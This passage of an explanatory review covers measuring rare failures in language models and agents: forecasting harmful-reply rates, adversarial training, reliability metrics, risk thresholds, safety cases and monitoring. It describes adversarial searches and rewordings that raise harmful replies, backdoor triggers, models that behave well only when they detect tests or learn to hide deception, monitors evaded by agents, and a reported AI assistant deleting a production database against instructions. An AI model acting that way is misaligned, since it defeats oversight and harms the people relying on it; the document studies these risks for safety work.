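| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the ranking of the models depended on the number of replies. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe at 1,000 replies per request.

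Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful reply would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. But for Olmo-3-7B, the same judge flagged replies to only 18% of requests. Unless it made many more mistakes on the other models' replies, false positives can't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

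### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance would not be enough for powerful AI systems. If such a system fails catastrophically, it may quickly do irreversible damage. A guarantee about average performance on the training data permits rare failures and does not cover new kinds of input. Christiano concluded that developers need assurance that a system will never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. He thought the difficulty of providing this assurance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might prove impossible.

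The argument depends on failures being irreversible. If developers can repair the damage and correct the model, they can learn from failures, and the average rate is a sensible measure of harm. If a single failure is unacceptable, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ per query, a failure is practically certain over a billion queries. Keeping the chance below 1% would require a rate of about 10⁻¹¹ per query, which is 1% divided by a billion. Aviation regulators reached their target by the same kind of division.

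Christiano distinguished *benign* failures, in which a system performs poorly in a situation it can't handle, from *malign* ones, in which it stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, though he accepted that one could still be disastrous in a high-stakes setting. He hoped developers could rule out malign failures, and listed three approaches to doing so.

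In *adversarial training*, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs. The adversary may miss some failures however long it searches. In Christiano's illustration, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. Searching a thousand times as long would then uncover only about ten more failures, and people outside the laboratory can together search far longer than any developer.

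The goal of *verification* is to prove that no input leads to bad behaviour. A proof would remove the need to search for such inputs, but proofs about large models are extremely hard, and nobody knows how to specify "bad behaviour" precisely enough to prove its absence.

*Transparency* means examining a model's internal workings to predict when it would fail. Christiano thought this more promising for malign failures, because training makes a model competent only in ways that it uses on the training data. The mechanisms behind a competent but harmful act should therefore already be active on that data, where researchers can study them. He warned that repeatedly training away the failures that researchers can understand might leave only those that they can't.

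Christiano expected these approaches to work better in combination, and better still if the overseer is more capable than the model. An early reader replied that they would eliminate some failures but would not provide a strong argument that none remained. This is a serious objection to treating the approaches as guarantees, but they could still lower the risk.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

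In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a harmless substitute for catastrophic failures. A language model was given three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction and wrote the next sentence. The sentence counted as a failure if it introduced a new physical injury to any character. A classifier rejected any sentence it scored as even slightly likely to do so.

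Without the filter, about 2.4% of sentences failed. With the first version of the classifier, the rate fell to about 0.003%, close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure. Contractors then searched for injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained it on the examples they found. Afterwards, the average time contractors needed to find a failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that assisted the search and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failure rate on ordinary excerpts did not improve.

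The two measurements describe different risks. At 3 failures per 100,000 sentences, someone reading random sentences at five seconds each would need about 46 hours on average to find a failure. A contractor searching for failures with the tool needed less than half an hour. The low average failure rate therefore offered little protection against a deliberate search, and it also did not reflect the improvement from adversarial training.

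Later that year, Redwood's researchers said their first account had been too positive. They had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but they still found failures in random samples, and some of the remaining failures were blatant. They did not conclude that adversarial training can't achieve high reliability, because poor choices in their own training process could explain the result.

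### Forecasting the worst queries

Testers can't send a billion queries before release, but they can learn more from each query they send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. Elicitation probabilities can show that one apparently safe query is a thousand times riskier than another, while a single reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time.

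In the earlier example, every query to the model that fails at random has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶. For the model with a trigger, the probability is 1 for one query and 0 for all others. Jones and colleagues use three measures that separate such cases:

- *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries;
- *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold;
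- *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad reply when each query gets one reply, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With a million queries at 10⁻⁶ each, the worst-query risk is only 10⁻⁶, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

To forecast these measures for a larger deployment, the researchers look only at the riskiest queries in a test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. They found that it approximately follows

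−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that they estimate from the test. This is a power law, because each tenfold increase in n multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent, from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. So if the worst of 1,000 test queries fails once in 10,000 replies, the worst of 100,000 queries in deployment would fail about once in ten.

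The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). On this scale the power law becomes a straight line against ln n, and they fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They justify this with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples approximately follow one of three distributions. The straight line follows from one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The researchers assume that the Gumbel distribution applies, and they support this partly by analogy with the way language models improve during training.

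### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers tested two of Anthropic's models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and versions of both from before safety training. They made forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk.

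For most of these tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a keyword in it, which a computer can calculate directly, without drawing thousands of replies. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends it into the tail. The table shows their average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors.

| Forecast | Typical error, ten riskiest queries | Typical error, bell curve |
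|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The bell curve fails for the same reason as the strength figures for supplier B's bolts. It also underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the riskiest queries. Developers would usually rather overestimate this risk than underestimate it.

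A typical error of a factor of 47 is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The typical error fell with larger tests, from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

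The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller but more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for useful information. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the test would also be the worst in deployment. The forecasts anticipated 75% of the trials in which a deployment query succeeded more than half the time but no test query did. Part of the improvement may come from the higher probabilities, because a probability already near 1 leaves little room for error.

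The method also worked for behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's own data elsewhere, then varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant. Their estimates of how often the behaviour occurred were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with about 12,600 for the bell curve. But a model's choice between two options might not predict what it would do in an open-ended task.

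The forecasts depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test, because only ten of them determine the line. In the example above, if the worst of the 1,000 queries had by chance come out at 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to about 1%. A test may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the power law holds.

The method also hasn't been tested at the scale developers need. The largest deployments in the experiments were less than a thousand times the size of the tests, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far. It might, but if deployment included a few triggers of a kind missing from the test, the worst queries would lie above the line, and the fit would not reveal those triggers.

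### Probabilities too small to sample

Jones and colleagues allow for randomness in the replies. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study the other source of rare failures, the inputs. They remove randomness from the replies by making the model always choose the most likely next token, then ask how often a random input leads to one particular token. This is a simplified version of the problem of the model with a trigger, and it has an exact answer.

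"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested how well various methods could estimate the probability of a rare output token from only 65,536 runs of a model. It used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as fragments of computer code and strings of Spanish words. Running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind gave the true frequencies. The methods were then tested on 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Ordinary sampling with 65,536 runs would almost always miss such a token and estimate its probability as zero.

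Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate. Suppose a model fails exactly when an input contains a certain word, and the word appears in one input in a million. A researcher could generate inputs that contain it half the time and count each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. If 50 of 100 generated inputs fail, the estimate is 50 ÷ 500,000 ÷ 100, or 10⁻⁶, which is correct. The hard part is finding which inputs to favour. One method adjusts each position in the input separately, while the other accounts for interactions between tokens.

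The other two methods don't search for failures, but record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimate how often it would stray far enough to produce the target token. The simpler method makes this estimate by fitting a bell curve. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records could yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently, an assumption that also failed for reactor pumps and for separately written programs.

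Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Importance sampling that adjusted each token position separately worked better on the smaller models, while the version that allowed for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to how tokens interact.

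Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that estimate the probability of a bad output without searching for inputs that cause it. Suppose a model contains a lock that opens only for a secret password. Importance sampling fails if nobody can find the password, but someone who understands the lock can calculate how many passwords would open it. Such methods might help with a model that behaves well only while it detects signs of testing, because its bad behavior could have triggers that no tester would think of. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output without first finding such an input.

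The experiment used unrealistic inputs and failures. Each position in the input was independent of the others, unlike in text that people write. The "failure" was a single token, which any developer could block, whereas the harmful behaviours that worry people take many tokens or several actions.

### Estimates in 2026

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied the same small models and found problems with how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which made the original score infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit known true probabilities, but a developer with a real model would not know those probabilities.

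Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They added a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, it might multiply nine probabilities of one in ten, each conditional on reaching the previous stage.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did best because its estimates were usually too high. For a catastrophic failure, a method that tends to overestimate the risk may be the better choice even if it is less accurate. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, even the "true" values are rough, since 4.3 billion runs produce only about four occurrences.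 Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety certificate.

Work on larger models has mostly studied random replies to fixed queries. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary replies would have only about a 5% chance of containing at least one failure.

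The researchers used this method, which takes less compute, to measure how much a request's wording affects the probability of a harmful reply. Another language model rephrased 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Some rewordings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³, a factor of 300 million. The lower estimate has little support, because the researchers checked their method against samples of 10,000 replies, which can't confirm probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. The higher estimates have better support, since ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful replies sooner.

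Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. This test was easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split probably put versions of the same requests in both groups.

Liu and colleagues estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs without needing a less safe model. They generate many replies in parallel and pause at intervals to copy the unfinished ones that seem to be heading towards the behaviour and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the estimate is correct on average. If a reply that represents 1 in 1,000 outcomes becomes ten copies, each represents 1 in 10,000.

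The best version of the method needed roughly half as many replies as ordinary sampling on a tiny story-writing model, where the rare behaviour had a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Versions that chose the wrong replies to copy did worse than ordinary sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method was more accurate than Angell and colleagues' method in three categories of harmful request. But the probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, high enough for ordinary sampling with the same budget to do about as well. That experiment provides little evidence about one-in-a-million failures in models of this size.

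The method can remain accurate when developers revise their definition of harm. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition after collecting the replies, which raised the true rate to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Their estimates from the same replies were mostly within 2% of the new rate. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low, because a model chosen to produce one kind of harm will rarely produce the kinds that developers add later.

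### Users who search for failures

All these estimates hold only for the queries the researchers chose. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source, and did not study what happens when the source changes. They suggest that developers build tests from past usage or run a small beta test before release. Such data would be much closer to real use than a list of harmful requests. But a beta test can't show how usage will change over time, and people may use a more capable model in ways that don't appear in its predecessor's records.

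A user who wants a harmful reply causes a larger change, because they can drop what fails and build on what nearly works. The queries in the forecasting experiments did not respond to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues found that even rewordings that were not meant to defeat the safety training moved some requests from practically no risk to a substantial one, which suggests how much deliberate attempts could matter. Nobody has shown that a forecast made from ordinary queries predicts how quickly such a person would succeed.

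The time a skilled searcher needs to find a failure, which Redwood measured, is more useful here than the failure rate per query. If finding a failure takes 26 minutes, 1,000 people who each search for an hour will find about 2,300, however low the rate is in ordinary use. But this time depends on the searchers' skill and tools, and it can fall suddenly when someone publishes a better method.

Outsiders can't easily check a developer's estimates. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's internal parameters, and Liu and colleagues got their best results by using a model's internal activity. Companies that keep their models private can run such tests themselves, but regulators and customers who can only send queries have to use ordinary sampling.

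Jones and colleagues propose that developers keep monitoring models after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in current traffic and use the power law to forecast how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. Updated forecasts would reflect gradual changes in use, but they would give little warning of a trigger that works the first time someone tries it.

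## Measured reliability of AI agents and proposed failure targets

When a language model only writes replies, people decide what to do with them. In an *AI agent*, the model also carries out actions, such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds, often many in a row without anyone checking each one. Developers usually compare agents by the share of test tasks they complete. That average can rise while dangerous failures stay as common as before, so some researchers now measure reliability separately. Others have asked whether AI should have failure targets like those for aircraft and reactors, and what those targets should be based on.

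### What a mean success rate hides

If every run has the same chance of failure and the runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs will succeed on eight in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To succeed on eight in a row 99% of the time, it would have to succeed on about 99.9% of its runs.

Another agent could have the same 90% average because it succeeds every time on nine tasks out of ten and fails every time on the other one. On a randomly chosen task, it has a 90% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs. Its users can learn which tasks to give to someone else, whereas users of the first agent can't predict which run will fail.

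Researchers sometimes report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, the first agent's chance is 99.999999%. This figure is useful if a program can check the results and keep a good one, as it often can with code. It does not help an airline whose agent issues a real refund on every attempt.

A mean success rate also counts all failures equally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A benchmark that scores only success and failure would count the deletion the same as a badly formatted date.

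The success rate that a developer chooses to report can change which model looks better. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or to 80%, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. In late 2025, its 50% estimate was longer for Claude Opus 4.5 (4 hours 49 minutes) than for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2 hours 42 minutes), but its 80% estimate was slightly shorter for Claude (27 minutes) than for GPT (32 minutes).

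Even an 80% success rate is far below what a safety-critical task would need. METR makes its estimates by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. If the curve through Claude's two figures held at higher success rates, Claude would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. This estimate is almost certainly wrong, because the curve describes ordinary failures and nobody has checked it at success rates that high.

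Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. An agent that takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 actions has about a 10% chance of taking at least one in a run of 1,000. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures.

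### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions taken from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
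| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when users reword a request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a combined score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

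For consistency of outcome, the researchers calculate the agent's success rate p on each task and average

(2p − 1)²

over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five. An agent that succeeds on three of the five scores only 0.04. The researchers chose this measure so that consistency would not depend on skill, which means a high score is not evidence of a low failure rate. With only five runs, the score is also somewhat generous. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, like a coin toss, would score 0.2 on average, because five tosses rarely divide evenly.

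The robustness metrics are also separate from skill. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when its tools start to fail scores 0.75, while an agent that succeeds 40% of the time with or without tool failures scores 1.

The combined measure of predictability is 1 minus the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so higher is better. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence scores 0.79. Its confidence is correct on average, but users can't tell which results to check. If it instead stated 95% confidence when it succeeded and 30% when it failed, it would score 0.97.

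The experiment covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and on 26 tasks from τ-bench that involve simulated airline customers. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off where possible. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

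### Two years of small gains

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Agents that could complete a task often did not complete it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Most agents still performed well when tools broke or formats changed, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

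Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. But on GAIA they were no better than older ones at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the most recent were worse. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare.

The overall score rose only slightly, partly because it gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, and two of the three robustness metrics were already close to their maximum for most models. The score also falls if an agent reaches the right result by a different route each time, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers. The low consistency of outcomes is stronger evidence of a problem, because anyone who relies on an agent needs it to succeed again on a task it has already done.

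The two benchmarks cover few of the tasks people give agents, and the researchers ran each with only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. They used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. When they included the flawed tasks, agents looked more overconfident because the benchmark marked some correct answers wrong. The AI judge could make similar mistakes about violations.

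Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They are replying to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. The objection holds for an agent that never fails, and an agent that succeeds on 99% of runs of every task must have a consistency score of about 0.96.

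They also argue that the required reliability should depend on how independently an agent works. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can use an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, but a company can't leave the same assistant in charge of its customers' accounts. This reasoning holds only if the reviewer catches the errors. Waymo's remote assistant in Austin failed to do so when a car sent a query about a school bus.

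### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare, severe failures. An agent that behaves safely on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower that score by only 0.0025, and a slight improvement in consistency could offset the loss. The researchers therefore recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that an agent has to meet regardless of its other scores.

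But their safety score is an average too. They calculate it as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent that causes a severe violation on 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that causes a minor violation on 4%. By this measure, deleting a database is as bad as four trivial breaches. The aviation severity ladder avoids this by giving each class of failure its own limit, so a manufacturer can't offset a catastrophic condition with fewer minor ones.

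The tests were also too small to measure severe failures. Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if all the runs were independent and an agent had no severe violations, the rule of three would support only a claim that the rate was below 2.3% per task. An agent that handled 10,000 customers a day could still make up to 230 severe errors daily.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

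*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems. Regulators already limit or monitor some of these systems based on how much computation was used to train them, and developers have set *capability thresholds*, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers a more direct approach, a *risk threshold*, which sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, as aviation's failure targets do.

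They don't propose a number for AI. Their one example, a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious user obtains a biological weapon, only illustrates the kind of risk a company might accept when it releases a model.

Other industries offer little help in choosing a limit for AI. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why many allow an individual a one-in-a-million risk of death per year. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequency ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000.

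A regulator could instead weigh risks against benefits. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate aviation's benefit for each death it risks, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because company revenue would leave out benefits such as scientific discoveries.

Analysts can use a risk threshold to decide which capabilities need safeguards. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of a biological attack. Analysts expect two groups a year to attempt one, and expect the model to raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The added risk is then about 2 in 1,000 per year, or 20 times the limit, so the developer would need safeguards that remove 95% of it. But if 20 groups tried each year, the same safeguards would leave the risk at ten times the limit.

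Nobody can currently estimate such inputs well. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split: companies know how people use their models, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no single assessor can determine the result. This would make deliberate bias harder but would not remove shared optimism. If five assessors each put the probability of a different step at half its true value, the combined estimate would be 32 times too low.

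A limit on AI risk would also need a unit, such as risk per release or risk per year. If each release of a model carried a 0.01% risk of a disaster, 100 releases a year would carry about a 1% annual risk. Regulators would also have to choose a baseline for comparison. If companies count only the harm that their own model adds to what rivals' models already make possible, each can call its contribution small while the total keeps growing.

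The main argument for a risk threshold is that a company that sets one in advance can't later decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But because risk estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. If an estimate exceeds the risk threshold, a company could, for example, have to notify its board or run further tests, but this wouldn't automatically block a release.

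### A reliability engineer's comparison

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from December 2025, compares AI with numerical limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of AI that surpasses humans, published it as the view of its author, a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil. The engineer uses four numbers, which have different units and origins.

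| Risk | Number | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One death from a single hazard at a well-run refinery | About 1 in 10,000 per year | The highest risk that such companies routinely accept, in the engineer's experience; close to an average American's risk of dying in a car crash |
| Death of the crew on a NASA spaceflight | 1 in 270 per mission | NASA's limit; crewed launches have actually failed about 1% of the time |
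| A nuclear explosion that ignites the atmosphere | 3 in a million | The limit above which the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the Manhattan Project |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 5% to 10% in total | The median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts |

The survey's lower figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer acknowledges that the survey covered the whole field of AI with no time frame, while industrial limits apply to one hazard for one year. Even spread over 20 years, a 5% risk would be about 0.25% a year, which is 25 times the refinery limit for a single death.

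The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Together, the largest of these reductions would lower the risk from 5% to 5 in 100,000, still about 17 times Compton's limit.

Compton's number is a poor basis for a target because it was one man's judgement, made before the physicists had done the calculation. It was also fairly lenient. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of 3 in a million meant an expected 7,000 deaths from a decision that almost none of them knew about. Each person's risk was three times the yearly limit that many regulators now set for individuals, and this comparison leaves out the loss of all future generations.

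The survey is an even weaker source, since it records opinions about something that has never happened. But even if its estimate were 10,000 times too high, the risk would still exceed Compton's limit. The comparison is therefore a good reason to ask AI companies how much risk they think remains after their safeguards. When the engineer wrote, no major company had published such an estimate. A developer can't use the comparison to set a limit on how often a particular agent may delete a file or leak a password.

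The engineer's account of hidden failures applies more directly to agents. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them by placing it in a simulation where it could gain something by doing so. If they then train the model to pass that test, it may learn to recognise tests and still deceive people elsewhere. The failure would then be hidden, and passing later tests would be no evidence that it was gone.

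### Safety cases without a failure rate

Some developers now want to use structured arguments instead of a single number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines *safety cases* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use them to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or release.

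In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any further frontier training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model is rewarded for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal it was working towards, but acknowledged that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new and complex behaviour appears as models become more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

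The requirements are mainly procedural. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team has to show how it will confine the model, monitor it and keep its behaviour in line with its instructions. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the team's argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the team has to respond. Any senior manager reviewing the case can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

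A written dissent could have helped in the MD-11 case, where the FAA's reviewers did not hear about a cracked lug that contradicted Boeing's conclusion. For this to work, the writer needs access to the raw evidence and must be free to upset colleagues. OpenAI's guidelines also give auditors access to check the safety case, which makes it harder to leave out inconvenient evidence.

Without a permitted failure rate, each reviewer must judge how much remaining risk is acceptable. Two reviewers could read the same evidence and apply limits that differ a thousandfold without realising it. Aviation regulators also accept flight software without a measured failure rate, but they first grade the severity of each failure, and they can cite a long safety record, while frontier AI has no comparable record.

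In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want to measure progress partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

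Perplexity is an average over a large amount of text, so it can show general progress but not whether a model will do something disastrous once in a million runs. A limit based on it would be a capability threshold. According to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that scores would be hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

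OpenAI also proposes that the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, which is closer to a failure target. A monitor has to act whenever an agent attempts something dangerous, so a regulator could limit the share of these attempts that the monitor misses, just as IEC 61508 limits failures per demand. The main difficulty would be collecting realistic attempts, especially from agents that try to avoid notice.

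### What high-reliability engineering requires

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI researchers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields, including long specifications of how a system should behave and how much error is acceptable. Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replies that those practices depend on knowledge nobody has about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who used to work alongside engineers building guidance systems and space instruments.

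By his account, such engineers know what a device should do in every situation that matters, which conditions it will meet, and how its parts produce its overall performance. They use tests to check that understanding. A test is much more useful if they can compare its measurements with their predictions than if they only learn whether the device worked, because a small mismatch may reveal something they overlooked. Byrnes's former colleagues could not test their instrument for the Parker Solar Probe inside the sun's outer atmosphere, yet it worked there the first time.

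An AGI that founded and ran a company would not fit this method. Its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of, so nobody could write down in advance what it should do each day. It would also change the world it worked in. Byrnes still considers deep understanding and careful testing the minimum for a system that has to work the first time, but he says nobody yet knows how to achieve them for AGI.

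Rabanser and colleagues find similar obstacles to defining a failure rate for today's agents. An agent might reach the right result by an unsafe route, so people don't agree on what counts as a failure. It might encounter any website or instruction, so there is no fixed mix of tasks over which to calculate a rate. The tools, data and users around it also keep changing. The researchers therefore present their metrics as a first step in measurement, not as estimates of a failure rate.

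One reply is that developers only need to specify what an agent must not do. A reader of Byrnes's essay cites Nancy Leveson's method of identifying unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, its designers can aim to keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Byrnes had anticipated this reply, arguing that a capable agent would look for loopholes in a list of banned actions and that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably respect the purpose of a rule as simple as "don't break the law".

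His objection is strong for rules that the agent has to interpret, but weaker for rules that other software can enforce. An agent without the password to a database can't use that password to delete the database, however the agent interprets its instructions. Designers can specify and test that restriction without knowing what the agent will try to do, though they still have to find every other route to the database.

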